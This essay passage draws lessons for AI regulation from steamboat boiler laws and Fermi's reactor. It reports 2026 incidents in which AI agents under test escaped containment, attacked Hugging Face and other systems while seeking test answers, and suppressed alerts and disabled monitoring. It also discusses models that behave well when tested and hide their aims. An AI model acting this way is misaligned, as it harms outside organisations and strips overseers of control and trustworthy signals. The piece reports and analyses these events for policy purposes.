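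They also expect slow adoption to leave time for learning, because organisations won't trust AI with important decisions until it has done well at less important ones. For the failures that still happen, they recommend *resilience*, meaning preparation that limits the damage and helps people recover. It includes early warning systems, mandatory accident reports, protection for whistleblowers and wide access to AI for defenders. For example, after the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators brought in circuit breakers that halt trading.

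*AI is not normal technology* objects that AI could differ from earlier technologies even if its effects arrive gradually at first. We can learn from a slow start how much time people have had so far, but the later stages could still go faster.

The Washington University law note that proposes the inspection service of 1871 as a model for an AI regulator draws other lessons from the steamboat acts. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest AI models to assess the risk of catastrophe and keep the ability to shut a model down. According to the note, the bill repeated the mistake of the 1838 act by leaving crucial details for later. The note recommends making rules as specific as those of the 1852 act and regulating how people use AI, as the 1871 act regulated the use of steamboats by limiting passengers.

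Specific rules can go out of date quickly, as the bill's threshold shows. It covered a model only if training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. One projection put the cost of that much computing at about $155 million in 2024 and $31 million in 2029, a fall of about 28 percent a year. At that rate, training a model just over the operations limit would have cost less than $100 million after about 16 months, and the bill would not have covered it. Congress could write a standard boiler into the law of 1852 because boilermakers would still be using similar riveted iron plates ten years later. For AI, the better precedent is the board of 1871, whose members could change the rules themselves.

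### Five conditions for learning from accidents

People could learn from boiler explosions because the explosions were highly visible and frequent enough to reveal patterns. They were also local, so one boat or mill blew up while the rest kept running, and society survived even the worst of them. Their cause stayed the same while people studied it, because iron weakened in the same way in the Franklin Institute's experiments of the 1830s as it did in the boilers that inspectors tested in the 1850s.

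AI companies' disclosures in 2026 can be used to check AI against these conditions. The disclosures concern *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, often without a person approving each step. During training and testing, agents repeatedly got into computer systems they had no permission to enter.

In July, in the most serious case OpenAI has acknowledged, agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped the environment meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's account in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. They reached five customer datasets.

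The law firm Dickinson Wright's article *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes another case, an attack in May that forced RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, to pause new sign-ups. Independent researchers later traced the attack to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI said it was investigating. Carlson's *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (2026) reports that agents also got into Australia's Medicare statistics service and altered another organisation's database.

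California says OpenAI told its investigators about more than 80 incidents in which the company lost control of agents during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the state's claims. Eighty cases are still plenty to learn from, but outsiders don't know how many tests OpenAI ran. Without that number, they can't tell whether more incidents would mean more dangerous agents, more testing or better detection.

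**Survivability.** The known damage has been limited. If all 80 incidents had the same chance of turning into a catastrophe, that chance would be at most about 1 in 27 by the rule of three. That limit is not very reassuring, and it doesn't apply to agents more capable than those in the record.

The intrusions were less local than boiler explosions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a country with lax rules would mostly harm itself, as with accidents in nuclear power stations. Their argument excludes cyberattacks on other countries, which they treat as deliberate misuse. But OpenAI's agents entered an Australian government website apparently without anyone at the company ordering it, so an accident at an American company affected another country. Unlike a crack in one boiler, a fault in an AI model is also present in every copy.

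According to California, OpenAI had made public only 27 of the incidents, about a third. RubyGems knew in May that it was under attack, but the connection to AI agents became public only later. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's July incident was reportable under the act but that future ones may not be.

Agents may also hide what they do, whereas a boiler did not conceal its cracks, even if they could be hard to find. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state cited OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

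**A fixed cause** is the condition that AI meets least well. Up to June 2026, a new model set or matched the record on Epoch AI's index about every seven weeks. If investigators take a year to explain a failure, the developer may already have replaced the model that failed. The replacement may also be harder to control. California cites research that OpenAI published about a month after its October disclosure, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A safety record from older models may therefore be as misleading as the 20,000 safe blasts at Oppau.

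A model's surroundings change more slowly than the model itself, so people can study weak barriers around a test, slow alarms and careless management in one incident and fix them before the next. Much of the response in 2026 dealt with these problems.

### What people changed after the intrusions

OpenAI said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting agents' internet access and adding monitoring. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company replaced the affected credentials, tightened access to its computing clusters and improved its alarms so that a serious warning now reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week. The improved alarms would help against both human intruders and future AI models.

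The attack also showed that restricting AI can hinder defenders. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Hugging Face couldn't defend itself with the leading American models because the US government had made their developers limit the models' cybersecurity abilities. It used Chinese models instead. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that such limits would have this effect. Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open security tools, though Platformer considers it mostly a lobbying effort.

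Legislators reacted much faster than Congress did to steamboats, when the first federal safety law came 22 years after the first fatal explosion. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a Democrat and a Republican in the House proposed security standards in early September. On 1 October two senators announced a bill that would make companies liable, in some cases criminally, if agents they build or run hack into other systems. In November *Wash. AG Proposes Notice Rule On AI Personal Data Access* (Riley, 2026) described a recommendation from Washington State's attorney general that organisations be required to tell residents when an AI agent gets into their personal data without authorisation. All of these were proposals, which can take years to become effective laws.

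In the meantime, existing law may not make clear who has to pay for the damage, Johnson (2026) finds in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*. Dickinson Wright quotes new terms from one large AI provider that make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Under those terms, the provider's designers would escape much of the blame, as the steam engineers in Leveson's paper did.

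California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants a court to make the company install monitoring and secure its test environments. The state also wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, too little to change how a company of that size behaves. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations differently or made OpenAI give up profits.

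The two sides also disagree about the cause. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the attorney general, Rob Bonta, blaming "an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI's spokesman replied that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. Both explanations could be true. The steamboat remedy of inspections and penalties should help a great deal if Bonta is right, but it may be less effective if OpenAI is right, because even a careful company would be working with a technology that nobody knows how to control reliably.

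### The argument from Fermi's understanding

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book behind the website *If Anyone Builds It*, use Chicago Pile-1 to argue that understanding matters more than inspections and rulebooks. High-school dropouts waiting for the draft stacked its bricks. Arthur Compton, who ran the laboratory, did not ask the university's president for permission because the president would have had to refuse. James Conant, a senior official in wartime research, reportedly turned white when he learned how the physicists had done it.

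*If Anyone Builds It* accepts that Fermi's predictions, which kept Chicago safe, could have been wrong. But the worst outcome would have been an abandoned city, and in 1942 the Americans had reason to fear a German bomb, so the risk was arguably worth taking. Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI developers understand their systems far less well and are risking far more. If the first large failure killed everyone or left an AI system permanently in control, nobody could use that failure to improve the next attempt.

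They also argue that disagreement among experts is no reason to relax. In their fictional dialogue, one character keeps adding bricks because scientists can't agree on how many would cause an explosion. The other answers that this disagreement is a reason to stop, because it proves nobody understands the pile yet.

But Fermi's success also depended on his nightly measurements of the unfinished pile. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI developers to learn from weaker systems in a similar way. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it stole them or ignored traffic laws, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it make important decisions.

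The intrusions of 2026 partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. The intrusions occurred during training and testing, when developers are supposed to discover faults, and OpenAI did change its practices. But the July incident fits less well with their view that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, because the agents harmed an outside company while OpenAI was still testing them. One of the models involved was more capable than anything OpenAI had released.

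Learning from weaker systems also requires their failures to resemble those of stronger ones. Fermi had good reason to expect this because the same physics governed a pile of 54 layers and one of 57, and he knew what to plot to predict when the pile would become critical. AI developers have no comparable curve for predicting when a model will start to evade its supervisors. A model that can recognise a test might behave well during it and badly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to catch it. OpenAI did discover that its agents had interfered with monitoring, which supports this view, but nobody knows how many cases developers have missed.

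Yudkowsky and Soares haven't proved that AI has a threshold beyond which the first failure is fatal. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic *misalignment*, in which an AI does disastrous things that neither its developer nor its user intended, a "speculative" risk because its true probability may be zero. They compare it with an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

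They are right that the threshold is unproven, but comparing AI to an asteroid understates how hard the risk is to measure. Astronomers could keep measuring the asteroid's path from a safe distance. The most informative way to test whether a very capable AI system is safe may be to build it, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider too dangerous. Research on weaker models can reduce the uncertainty, but only to the extent that more capable systems behave in the same way.

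### Which AI harms resemble boiler explosions?

| Harm | Does it fit the boiler pattern? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty medical tool or self-driving car | Yes | Failures are local, and investigators can trace them |
| Intrusions by agents during tests | Partly | There are many cases, but outsiders see only some, and the agents keep changing |
| Damage from social media feeds | Poorly | Researchers struggle to show what caused the harm |
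| One fault in a system that runs on most people's devices | Poorly | The first serious failure could affect everyone at once |
| An AI system that hides its aims until nobody can stop it | No | Its good record would be misleading, and people might get no second attempt |

The sepsis-detection tool made by the health-software company Epic is an example of the first kind. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already noticed. Investigators found the mistake, and other developers can check for it.

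The harms of social media feeds are gradual but hard to trace to the product, so slow change doesn't guarantee that people will learn from them. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast feeds with cars, where people can usually tell whether the product caused an injury.

Narayanan and Kapoor give a single fault on most people's devices as an example of an accident that market pressure might not prevent, since bankruptcy would punish the company only after the catastrophe. Such an accident could happen without a runaway in AI research or an AI with hidden aims. Wide use could turn an ordinary software fault into a disaster, much as crowding made an ordinary boiler failure on the *Sultana* so deadly. Governments can reduce that danger without settling the argument about thresholds, by limiting how much any one AI system controls and requiring backups that don't share its faults.

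Intrusions by AI agents could become more or less dangerous. If companies had to report every loss of control and how many tests they ran, outsiders could calculate failure rates and see which precautions work. But if companies give these agents access to power grids or banks before they can reliably contain them, the kind of failure that now exposes a few datasets could do far more damage.
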